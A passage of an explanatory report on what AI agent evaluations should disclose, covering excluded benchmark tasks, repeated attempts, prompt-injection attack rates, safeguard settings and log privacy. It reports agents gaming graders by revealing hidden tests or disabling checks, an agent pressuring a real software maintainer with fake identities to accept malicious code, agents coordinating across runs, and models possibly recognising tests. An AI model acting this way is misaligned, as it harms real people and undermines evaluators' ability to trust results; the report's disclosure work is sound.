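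The researchers' software can fill in part of the manifest because it logs which fields a scoring script reads. For a custom script, the author still has to declare some of the information lost in scoring. If privacy or licensing prevents full publication, the card lists the missing material and the reason, and shows whether readers get a full record, an edited one, restricted access, a summary or only a description.

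Keeping the whole record is useful because later readers may have questions that the original tester didn't think of. The public dataset GAP was built to check whether agents refuse harmful requests in their written replies. Masters and colleagues took the 4,855 runs with safe replies and looked at what the agents had done with their tools. In 1,002 of these runs (about 21%), the agent had made a forbidden tool call, and in 997 of those it had also visibly refused the request. Someone with only the refusal score could not have discovered this without paying to run the agents again.

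Another of their re-analyses used logs from a system that proves mathematical theorems. All 44 one-step attempts succeeded, compared with 74 of the 864 longer ones. The system presumably needs more steps on harder theorems, so this doesn't mean that a larger budget makes it worse, and the researchers describe the pattern as an association.

The team has released 21 example rollout cards, 17 of which contain run traces. The format works with any evaluation software, but the researchers acknowledge that a card can't stop selective reporting. A tester could run a benchmark five times and publish a flawless card for only the best run.

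### What a score from several attempts needs

"Best of five" can describe two different systems. If the tester uses the benchmark's hidden tests to pick the winning attempt, the score is pass@5, and a user without those tests can't expect to match it. If the agent itself chooses which one answer to submit, the score reflects performance a customer could get, at about five times the cost of one attempt. Testers therefore need to state how many attempts they made, who or what chose between them, and whether the chooser could see the test results.

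A report should also state whether each attempt started fresh. For example, Aider's polyglot coding benchmark lets a model retry each exercise once, as OpenAI explained when it reported GPT-4.1's results. Scores on that benchmark can therefore include successes on the second try, even though they look like single-attempt rates.

Developers sometimes choose between settings as well as attempts. The scores in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) are the highest the model achieved with or without extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering. Anthropic named the setting it used for each benchmark but didn't publish the lower score. Picking the higher of two noisy scores inflates the result a little. If both settings were equally good and each score had a standard deviation of 2 points, the higher score would be about 1.1 points too high on average.

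An average over several attempts avoids this problem but hides how consistent the agent is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example from tests with six attempts at each task. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its best-of-six score on these tasks would be about 67%, its score for succeeding all six times would be about 33%, and its average would be somewhere in between.

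An agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time has a 26% chance of succeeding six times in a row (0.8⁶), so even six successes in six attempts are limited evidence of reliability. Anyone who writes that an agent "reliably" solves a task should give the number of attempts.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the research behind the Princeton group's request that NIST include reliability in its guidance. The group tested agents repeatedly on GAIA and τ-bench's airline tasks. According to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, every model had a substantial gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time. Agents tended to take similar types of action in each run but in a different order, and their token use varied widely.

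The group also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Its explanation is that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their behavior has more room to vary. The results come from only two benchmarks, and the group found that an agent can be reliable on one type of task and unreliable on another. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that the model with the highest average is the most dependable.

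### The 23 tasks that OpenAI left out

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark has 500 tasks, but the score covered only 477. OpenAI listed the other 23 by name in a footnote to *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) and said they could not run on its infrastructure. *Introducing GPT‑5*, the main announcement, describes the 477 as a fixed subset that the company had validated on its own systems.

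The missing tasks limit what the score can tell readers about the full benchmark. If an agent scores $s$ on the tasks that remain after a tester excludes $m$ out of $N$, then

$$\frac{s(N-m)}{N} \;\le\; \text{score on all } N \text{ tasks} \;\le\; \frac{s(N-m)+m}{N}$$

For GPT-5, the lower limit, which counts all 23 as failures, is 0.749 × 477 / 500, or about 71.5%. The upper limit, which counts them all as successes, is about 76.1%.

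Where GPT-5 falls in this range determines whether it beat Claude Opus 4.1. Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500 tasks, noting that OpenAI's scores came from a 477-task subset. GPT-5 appeared to be 0.4 points ahead, but it would be 3 points behind if all 23 missing tasks counted as failures. It would need to solve about 15 of them to match Claude's score.

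The lower limit probably understates GPT-5's ability. If the 23 tasks were about as hard as the others, GPT-5 might well have solved 15 of them, since that would be a success rate of about 65%, below its rate on the other tasks. Neither model had a clear lead, particularly since repeated runs on this benchmark can differ by more than 2 points.

There is also good evidence that OpenAI didn't choose the exclusions to raise GPT-5's score, because it had listed the same 23 tasks when it announced GPT-4.1 earlier in 2025. It said then that GPT-4.1's score would fall from 54.6% to 52.1% if the excluded tasks counted as failures. It didn't give the equivalent figure for GPT-5, although readers can calculate it from the footnote.

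The footnote doesn't give the number of attempts, but the 74.9% score is probably an average over several. A single run on the 477 tasks couldn't produce it, because solving 357 gives 74.8% and solving 358 gives 75.1%.

Other testers also dropped tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch excludes 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its systems, for instance because a test needs network access. Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7, then fixed the problems and used all 500 for later models. The exclusions therefore seem to reflect fixable engineering problems more than permanent limits of the benchmark.

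SWE-bench Verified has since lost most of its value for comparing leading models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. By 1 September 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard scored between 96.2% and 97.0%, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on the benchmark. These scores are so close that excluding 23 tasks could easily change the order. The top model's 97% corresponds to 15 failures, so excluding those 15 tasks would give it a perfect score.

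### Successes that testers disqualify

When an agent passes the grader by cheating, the tester has three options. Suppose 100 attempts consist of 50 honest successes, 20 passes by cheating and 30 failures. METR faced this choice when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's estimates are time horizons for a 50% chance of success.

| Treatment of cheating | Score in the invented example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
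|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 50/100 = 50% | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Discard the attempt | 50/80 = 62.5% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | 70/100 = 70% | More than 270 hours |

METR (2026) doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust, and its task set gives unreliable results above 16 hours. The spread between the estimates is still remarkable because all three come from the same recorded runs.

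In one task, the model cheated by hiding code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold, but it notes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

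Discarding the suspect attempts itself affects the results. In METR's case, it left no data for several long tasks that would have been particularly informative, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours. Agents may also be more likely to cheat when they are stuck, so discarding those attempts can remove runs that would otherwise have failed.

Counting attempts that used a shortcut as failures is METR's standard method and seems the best default for a headline score. But it may understate what a model can do, since an agent that took a shortcut might have solved the task if the shortcut had been closed. This is a problem when someone uses a low score as evidence of safety. METR did conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, but it based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

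The drop in METR's estimate for GPT-5.4, from about 13 hours to about 6, had already shown the same problem on a smaller scale. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article by Smith, gives the lower figure as 5.7 hours and puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12. If those figures are right, which of the two models came first depended on how cheating was treated.

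Cheating rates can also be very low. CAISI built an AI tool to search the logs of its own past evaluations, and *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) reports the results.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Runs that succeeded by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
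| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
| CAISI's internal CVE-Bench | Crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness | 4.8% |

Hamin and Edelman distinguish between finding an answer the agent shouldn't have had (the first two rows) and exploiting a flaw in the grader (the last two). The percentages are shares of all runs, so they can understate the effect. For example, if agents succeeded in 20% of their CVE-Bench runs, the 4.8% would be nearly a quarter of the successes.

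These rates are far below Cursor's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Cursor tested a different benchmark and calculated a share of successes. CAISI also searched older logs and may have missed some cases, so its figures are minimums. But the difference is too large to assume a typical rate of cheating and adjust for it.

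Testers also have to judge what counts as cheating. CAISI's definition covers any solution that exploits a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the test implements it. Crashing a server is cheating by this definition if the task is supposed to measure whether an agent can exploit a particular weakness, but a company worried about attacks on its website might count the crash as a successful attack. The tester therefore has to publish its rule for disqualifying runs as well as the number disqualified.

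*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long software tasks, used a language model to help review 1,300 runs and to give each a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Honest work scores about 0. The first suspicious action, such as reading a solution file or probing the grader, raises the score to about 0.3, and a deliberate bypass in the submitted work raises it to 0.85 or more. With a published scale, readers can see how many runs have uncertain, middling scores and whether a stricter rule would change the result.

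METR also uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs, and several people review the flagged runs before METR finalizes the scores. The review takes time, but a language model's flag alone seems a poor reason to overturn a result.

### The numerator and the denominator

A score is a fraction, and most of the problems above come from leaving out how the tester calculated the top or the bottom. For an averaged score, the minimum statement needs the number of tasks in the benchmark, the number excluded and why, the attempts per task, and a count of every outcome. In an invented example based on SWE-bench Verified, it could read:

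> "We excluded 23 of the 500 tasks before testing because their reference solutions failed on our system (list attached). The agent made four fresh attempts at each of the other 477 tasks, or 1,908 attempts in total. Of these, 1,400 succeeded, 458 failed, 30 passed but were disqualified for reading hidden tests, and 20 crashed. We count disqualified passes and crashes as failures, so the score is 1,400/1,908, or 73.4%."

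A reader who prefers a different rule can now apply it without asking the tester for anything:

| Reporting rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1,400/1,908 | 73.4% |
| Leave out the crashes | 1,400/1,888 | 74.2% |
| Accept the disqualified passes | 1,430/1,908 | 74.9% |
| Count the excluded tasks as failures | 1,400/2,000 | 70.0% |

Calculating a best-of-four or every-time score requires the counts for each task, not just the totals. A small file with one row per task would provide these counts. If the published score is itself the best of several attempts, the tester also has to explain in the statement how they chose the best attempt.

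The statement should include the number of reruns and the rule for allowing them. METR often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and replacing a crashed attempt is fine. But a tester who checks only failed runs for technical faults, and reruns the faulty ones, gives the agent extra chances to succeed.

The report should also state how many times the tester ran the whole benchmark before publishing. A tester who ran it five times and reported only the best result could give every count in the example accurately and still publish an inflated score.

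## What must a safety result disclose about attacks and safeguards?

Readers of a security test may most need to know about the tester's most successful attack, because an attacker often has to succeed only once. A result such as "1% attack success" could describe an agent that is very hard to subvert or one that a patient attacker could subvert in an afternoon. To tell which, readers need to know which attacks the tester tried, what the attacker knew, how many attempts the attacker had and which safeguards were on.

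Most of the evidence here concerns agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection. An attacker puts instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent follows them instead of doing what its user asked.

### From one attempt to a hundred

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

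$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ = 1% and independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) plots the same formula for rates of 1%, 3% and 5%, but labels the curves hypothetical because real attempts depend on each other. Near-copies of a failed attack tend to fail too, while an attacker who learns from each failure becomes more likely to succeed. Some targets are also much easier than others, and an operator may notice the early attempts and block the rest.

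A 1% success rate is therefore compatible with very different outcomes:

| What lies behind the 1% | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 1% chance | 63% |
| One target in 100 always gives way and the rest never do; the attacker picks one at random and keeps trying | 1% |
| One attack in a set of 100 always works and the rest never do; the attacker tries them all | 100% |

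*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests from January 2025 in which CAISI measured the effect of repeating attacks. CAISI tried to make an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to taking the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt per attack and 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed, so the most likely explanation for the 80% is that some targets were easy and others nearly impossible. CAISI also recommends reporting the rate for each task, since an average gives equal weight to the harmless email and the ransom demand.

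A much larger test followed in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They found at least one successful attack on every model. The researchers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models, which gives three ways to describe how well a model held up:

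| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Previously successful attacks that worked in the rerun | 2.5% | 45% |
| Scenarios that participants broke at least once | 35% (13 of 37) | 100% (37 of 37) |

Opus 4.5 looks about 17 times as secure as Gemini by the first measure but only about three times as secure by the last.

Its 0.5% attack success rate comes from about 12,000 attempts, or about 324 per scenario. Participants broke 13 of the 37 scenarios, but should have broken about 30 if the attempts had been independent and evenly spread. They could choose their own targets, so uneven effort may explain part of the difference, but some scenarios were probably also much harder than others.

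The reruns are more direct evidence that attempts depend on each other. When the researchers repeated attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model. An attacker without a working attack might succeed against Opus 4.5 once in 200 attempts, but one who has a working attack can expect to succeed at least half the time.

The share of scenarios in which at least one of the first $k$ attempts succeeds, given for several values of $k$, is more useful than the average rate. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends choosing those values before the test so that the tester can't pick the most flattering one afterwards. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) uses the complement, the share of scenarios that resist the first $k$ attempts.

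A report should define what counts as one of the $k$ attempts, because studies count them differently. In the competition, an attempt was one try at an attack on one model. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), an attempt is a complete automated search for an attack, which may involve many queries. The agent-swarm study counts single queries, up to 320 per scenario, but its attackers started with a database filled during earlier runs against an older Gemini model, and those runs don't count towards the 320. An attacker without that database would presumably need more attempts to do equally well.

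### Old attacks and new ones

The choice of attacks can matter even more than the number of attempts. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that CAISI tested was among the models most resistant to the attacks in AgentDojo, a public test of agent hijacking. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) at the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for this model, and the strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time.

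The team developed the attacks on one random set of tasks and tested them on another, so the 81% doesn't come from tailoring the attacks to the test tasks. The attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces that the team hadn't used to develop them.

According to *AutoPI* (2026), most published attack success rates still come from a fixed set of attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks with malicious instructions, mostly ones found on real websites. When an attack failed, an automated attacker revised it and tried again, making up to 64 attempts in total.

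| Model | Original attack | After up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 94% |

Against an attacker who adapts, Sonnet 5 is clearly the most resistant model and Kimi K2 the least. A buyer who saw only the results for the original attacks would rank Sonnet 5 fourth and Kimi K2 roughly level with GPT-5.5. Much of Sonnet 5's remaining weakness was to attacks that only changed its answer (41%), while attacks that made it change something, such as a file or a message, succeeded on 8% of the relevant tasks.

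In the right-hand column, the attacker could revise the attack and also had up to 63 more tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which studies attempts to get models to answer requests they should refuse, recommends a control in which the unmodified request is repeated as many times as the attacker gets to try. Without this control, readers can't tell how much of the rise from 0.5% to 65% came from better attacks and how much from extra tries. The same study found that changing the budgets of two attack methods reversed their ranking, so a claim that one attack is stronger than another should also state their budgets.

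Fixed attack sets are still useful because a developer can run the same attacks on each new version of an agent and easily see whether an old weakness has returned. But it is a mistake to present the result as a measure of the agent's resistance to attackers in general.

Competitions also have to identify their attacks by date. Gray Swan reran its competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model developed by Reflection. Dziemian and colleagues had planned to use new scenarios and current models in each round, so results of 2% in one round and 1% in another may be little help in judging which model is safer.

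### What the attacker knew and what counted as success

Participants in the Gray Swan competition knew more than most criminals would. They could read the agent's conversation with its user before writing an attack, and they knew which harmful action they had to cause. But they could place text in only one spot, and the attack had to succeed within one agent turn.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn. That is reasonable as far as the attackers' knowledge goes, but the rates average over participants with very different levels of skill. A few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results, and an expert working full time on one target might do far better than the average.

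After each failed attempt, the automated attacker in *BrowseSafe++* received an analysis of what the agent had done. Someone who posts malicious text on a website and waits for a stranger's agent to visit would usually get much less feedback.

The definition of success can also change a rate several times over. To count as a success in the competition, an attack normally had to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its published rate of 8.5%. The concealment rule makes sense for studying attacks that users won't notice, but it excludes attacks that may harm users even if they find out immediately, such as sending their data to a stranger.

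An attack success rate also depends on what it is divided by. Participants could see the agent's response to an attack before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The researchers divide by attempts and say so. A report that gave an attack success rate of 12.8%, without stating the denominator, would describe the same events.

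### Safeguards on, off or partly off

"Safeguards off" can mean at least two things, because developers both train models to refuse harmful requests and surround the released product with classifiers (filters that detect and block misuse) and monitoring. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company ran the models without the classifiers and monitoring but with their safety training. It distinguishes these models from "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training and which the company sometimes uses in testing.

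| Version tested | Safety training | Classifiers and monitoring | What the result best describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | No | Off | What the model is able to do |
| Ordinary model, filters off | Yes | Off | What the model attempts when nothing blocks it |
| Released product | Yes | On | What a customer or attacker would face |

A tester measuring ability has good reason to switch safeguards off, because refusals can make a capable model look weak. Suppose an agent refuses 40 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 30 of the other 60. Its score is 30% if refusals count as failures and 50% on the tasks it attempted. Neither figure shows how it would have done on the 40 it refused, which is why OpenAI wants reports to include a count of refusals.

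Refusals can distort a defensive test as well. *BrowseSafe++* also measured how well models recognise web pages with malicious instructions, and Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge 25% to 30% of the pages. Of the harmless pages it did judge in their original web format, it wrongly flagged 6.5%. If each refusal counts as a warning, the figure is 23.6%. A company that plans to block every page the model refuses to judge should use the higher figure.

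A result obtained without safeguards should not be treated as a description of the product. For the agent-swarm study, the testers ran Gemini models without safety classifiers or outside defences against prompt injection. The results show how well the models themselves resist attacks, but someone using a Google product with those defences would face a different risk. In the Gray Swan competition, most models ran with extended reasoning switched off to make the comparison fair to models that lack it. The report should disclose this setting too, because in the reruns 35% of attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded without reasoning and 30% with it.

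A safety result has to disclose more than whether the safeguards were on, because attackers will try to bypass them. Any claim about a safeguard has to name the attacker it is meant to stop. OpenAI describes a UK AISI test in which experts found a single method of bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied, then built a custom scaffold to make the attack more effective. A test with simple prompts would have supported a much narrower claim. OpenAI also warns that a test with an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the danger.

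Finally, a security result needs some evidence that the agent is still useful, since an agent that ignores every email can't be hijacked through email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks* reports how often agents complete their ordinary tasks with and without an attack, which would reveal a defence that works by making the agent useless.

### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, UK AISI gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, and some targeted real people and organisations instead. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the most serious case, in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

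UK AISI had tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. How alarming this sounds depends on the denominator:

| Runs counted | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| The other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |

The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. So the nine runs are weaker evidence of how often Mythos 5 would start behaving this way by itself than nine out of 43 independent trials would be.

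Readers also needed to know that UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped from a sealed environment, and that it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the company deploys these safeguards with generally released models such as Fable 5. The 21% is therefore not the chance that a customer's agent will attack someone.

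In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. UK AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way. These conditions only partly explain the behaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

A comparison with the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in the same week shows why these details matter. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests and found six in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In those runs, the prompt had falsely told the models that they had no internet access. "Claude attacked real targets during a hacking test" is true of both cases, but a model that was misinformed about its surroundings is a different problem from one that wasn't.

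### Rates from the follow-up tests

UK AISI then investigated whether the behaviour was a one-off. It published a summary in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), and the full results are in a technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, again with cyber classifiers off, and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

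| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason in the model's reasoning for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
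| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it met or predicted obstacles, so it might attack in an easier environment. Opus 4.8 often filled its context window, and its rate might have been higher in longer runs.

The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 may be a large improvement in safety, but Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of it comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that they were being tested than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

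Safety results can also depend on whether testers question a model or watch it work. The researchers edited the agent's notes in up to 16 places to make it clearer that the software maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 generally said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every observed run. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. *BrowseSafe++* similarly reports that in 74% of the cases where a model was hijacked into following malicious instructions, the same model had flagged those instructions as an attack in a separate test. An agent that behaves badly could therefore get an excellent score on a safety test based on questions and answers.

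UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since paused its riskiest hacking evaluations and resumed most work around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring. These precautions are sensible, but they also change the conditions under which models are tested. A model tested after October may score lower than its predecessor did in June only because it had less internet access.

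### A minimum set of fields

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends reporting the definition of success, the attacker's access and the resources used. Combining these with OpenAI's list for claims about safeguards and the conditions that mattered in the July test gives a workable minimum:

| Field | What to state |
|---|---|
| Success | What had to happen, who or what judged it, and whether the rate counts attempts, runs or scenarios |
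| Attack set | The number, source and date of the attacks, and whether anyone adapted them to this agent |
| Attacker | Skill, time and computing budget, knowledge of the agent, and feedback after each failure |
| Attempts | What counts as one, the limit per scenario, the stopping rule, and results at several limits |
| System | Model version, scaffold and permissions; which safeguards were on; any difference from the released product |
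| Ordinary use | Success on normal tasks, refusals and false alarms |
| Setting | Real or simulated targets, internet access, instructions about scope, known faults, and signs that the agent recognised the test |

A test of how an agent behaves without an attacker, such as the one in July, can leave out the attack set and attacker fields, but the other fields still apply.

None of this has to be long. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) covers the safeguard setting, the reason for it and the use of simulated targets in a few sentences. For a hijacking test, an invented disclosure could read:

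> "We tested the released agent, with its standard filters, on 50 simulated scenarios without internet access. Two experienced testers spent five days adapting attacks to it on 30 other scenarios. They could see its replies but not its reasoning. We counted an attack as successful if software detected private data going to an outside address, even if the user could have noticed. Each attempt was one message, and testers stopped at the first success or after 100 attempts. They broke 1 scenario at the first attempt, 6 within 10 attempts and 14 within 100. With the filters off, the figures were 3, 15 and 27. Without attacks, the agent completed 88% of ordinary tasks and refused 2%. We saw no sign that it recognised the test."

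From the statement, a reader can work out that the agent's failure rate rises from 2% to 28% as the attacker keeps trying, and that the filters prevent about half of the break-ins within 100 attempts. The statement doesn't reveal how any attack worked, which testers have most reason to withhold.

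## What should stay private, and how can outsiders check the rest?

Testers can publish most run conditions without harming anyone. Knowing the token limit, the number of attempts and the number of crashed runs doesn't help an attacker and gives little help to a competitor. The good reasons for secrecy mostly apply to a test's tasks, its attacks and some of what the run logs record. However, publishing a condition doesn't prove it is accurate, and some conditions are much easier to check than others.

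### Tasks and attacks

Published tasks may end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well because they were trained on the answers. Developers can also use published tasks to generate similar ones for training. Some benchmark builders add a "canary string" to their files, a unique marker that can help reveal whether a model was trained on them. ISED, Canada's innovation department, advises evaluators to go further and keep some tasks private, because it is hard to keep anything public out of training data.

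Evaluators can then compare scores on the two parts. If a model solves 80% of the public tasks but only 55% of equally hard private ones, its training data probably included the public tasks or close copies of them. How much to hold back is still under debate, but ISED thinks the risk would fall substantially only if a large proportion were withheld.

Testers can disclose the number of tasks, which ones they excluded and the agent's time limit without risking contamination. Run logs are riskier to publish because they contain the task and often the answer. A tester whose benchmark is partly private can publish logs for the public tasks only.

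The case for withholding attacks is stronger. A log of a successful attack is close to instructions for repeating it, and many of the attacks that succeeded in Gray Swan's competition worked again when researchers reran them. But readers mainly need to know how strong the attacks were, and a tester can show this by reporting the attackers' skill, time and number of attempts. The tester can give the attacks themselves to the developer and a government institute, as STREAM already allows for sensitive details.

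### Scaffolds, prompts and logs

Developers may regard their scaffolds and prompts as trade secrets, since a rival could copy in a day what took months to tune. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside testing has to protect both the developer's system and the evaluator's held-out tests. An evaluator who runs private tasks on a developer's servers may reveal them to the developer.

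Trade secrecy is a fair reason to withhold a prompt's text or a scaffold's code, but a poor one to withhold whether the agent had a web browser or what happened when its context window filled up. A developer with a private scaffold can also publish a second score from a public scaffold. Outsiders could then try to reproduce the second score, and the gap between the two scores would show roughly how much the private scaffold adds.

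Complete logs are cheap to store but can be expensive to read. Suppose 2,000 attempts each produce a log of a million tokens. At about four characters per token, that is 8 gigabytes of plain text, though screenshots would take far more space. Having a language model read all of it once would cost $4,000 at an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, and a tester still refining the questions may need several passes.

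Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reply in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that reviewing logs is still cheaper than the alternatives, because an agent calls its model at every step, while a reviewing model reads the log only a few times. They also expect a close reading of a few logs to be more informative than paying for extra runs. That seems right for a tester who already has a score and wants to know whether to believe it.

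Private data is a more serious concern, because logs can contain passwords and personal details from emails or web pages. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises people to review and redact agent logs before publishing them, or to keep them private if they aren't sure what the logs contain. It describes a tool for one coding agent that removes known secrets, scans for others, has a language model review the result, and uploads only the sessions that pass.

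The amount of redaction a log needs depends on the test. Mei Davis is an invented customer, so logs of her return expose nobody, but UK AISI's July test involved a real software maintainer. For sensitive logs, Kirgis and colleagues suggest anonymising the data and giving independent evaluators restricted access. The tester should also mark what is missing and why, as is done in rollout cards, because readers can't otherwise tell a deleted step from one that never happened.

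### Forms that invite gaming

A fixed reporting form can encourage testers to fill in the boxes without thinking about what else matters. ISED expects evaluators to use templates more, but warns that overly rigid ones could encourage gaming or limit innovation. Carro, Burnell and colleagues argue in *PREP-Eval* that factsheets completed after testing can make questionable practices look respectable and give readers a false sense of quality.

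Forms also go out of date. One designed for single questions would have no field for compaction, for example.

A disclosure form could reasonably combine a short set of required fields, covering things every agent test has (tasks, attempts, budget, scaffold), with an open question about anything else that could have changed the result. The required fields should stay the same within each version of the form, because if every tester could choose which fields to fill in, results would be hard to compare and omissions hard to notice.

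### The Canadian guidance

ISED's default is to disclose as much as possible, with expectations in proportion to the system's potential impact and risks. At a minimum, evaluators should report:

- the purpose of the test and the uses its results apply to;
- what they measured and how;
- the model or system they tested and its settings;
- the caveats and limits on interpreting the results, including statistical uncertainty;
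- any potential conflicts of interest.

The guidance adds detail to most of these. For instance, evaluators who use a language model as a judge should report its version, its prompt and the extent to which people checked its verdicts. Almost every score should have a confidence interval. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may be no better.

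The minimum includes little detail specific to agents. It doesn't list the scaffold, budget or number of attempts, which would all have to come under "settings" or "how". ISED acknowledges that complex systems can need a lot of detail and refers readers to a companion post from Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

ISED is more specific about what to withhold. It distinguishes three audiences and describes three types of sensitive material, which the table combines:

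| Material | Public | Trusted bodies, such as governments and oversight bodies | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous datasets, such as questions about weapons | How evaluators built and checked the dataset, with metadata and possibly synthetic examples | The contents, after vetting and if they need them | The contents, on the same conditions |
| Attack methods | A general description that doesn't reveal the technique | The methods, sent securely | The methods and the weaknesses they exposed |
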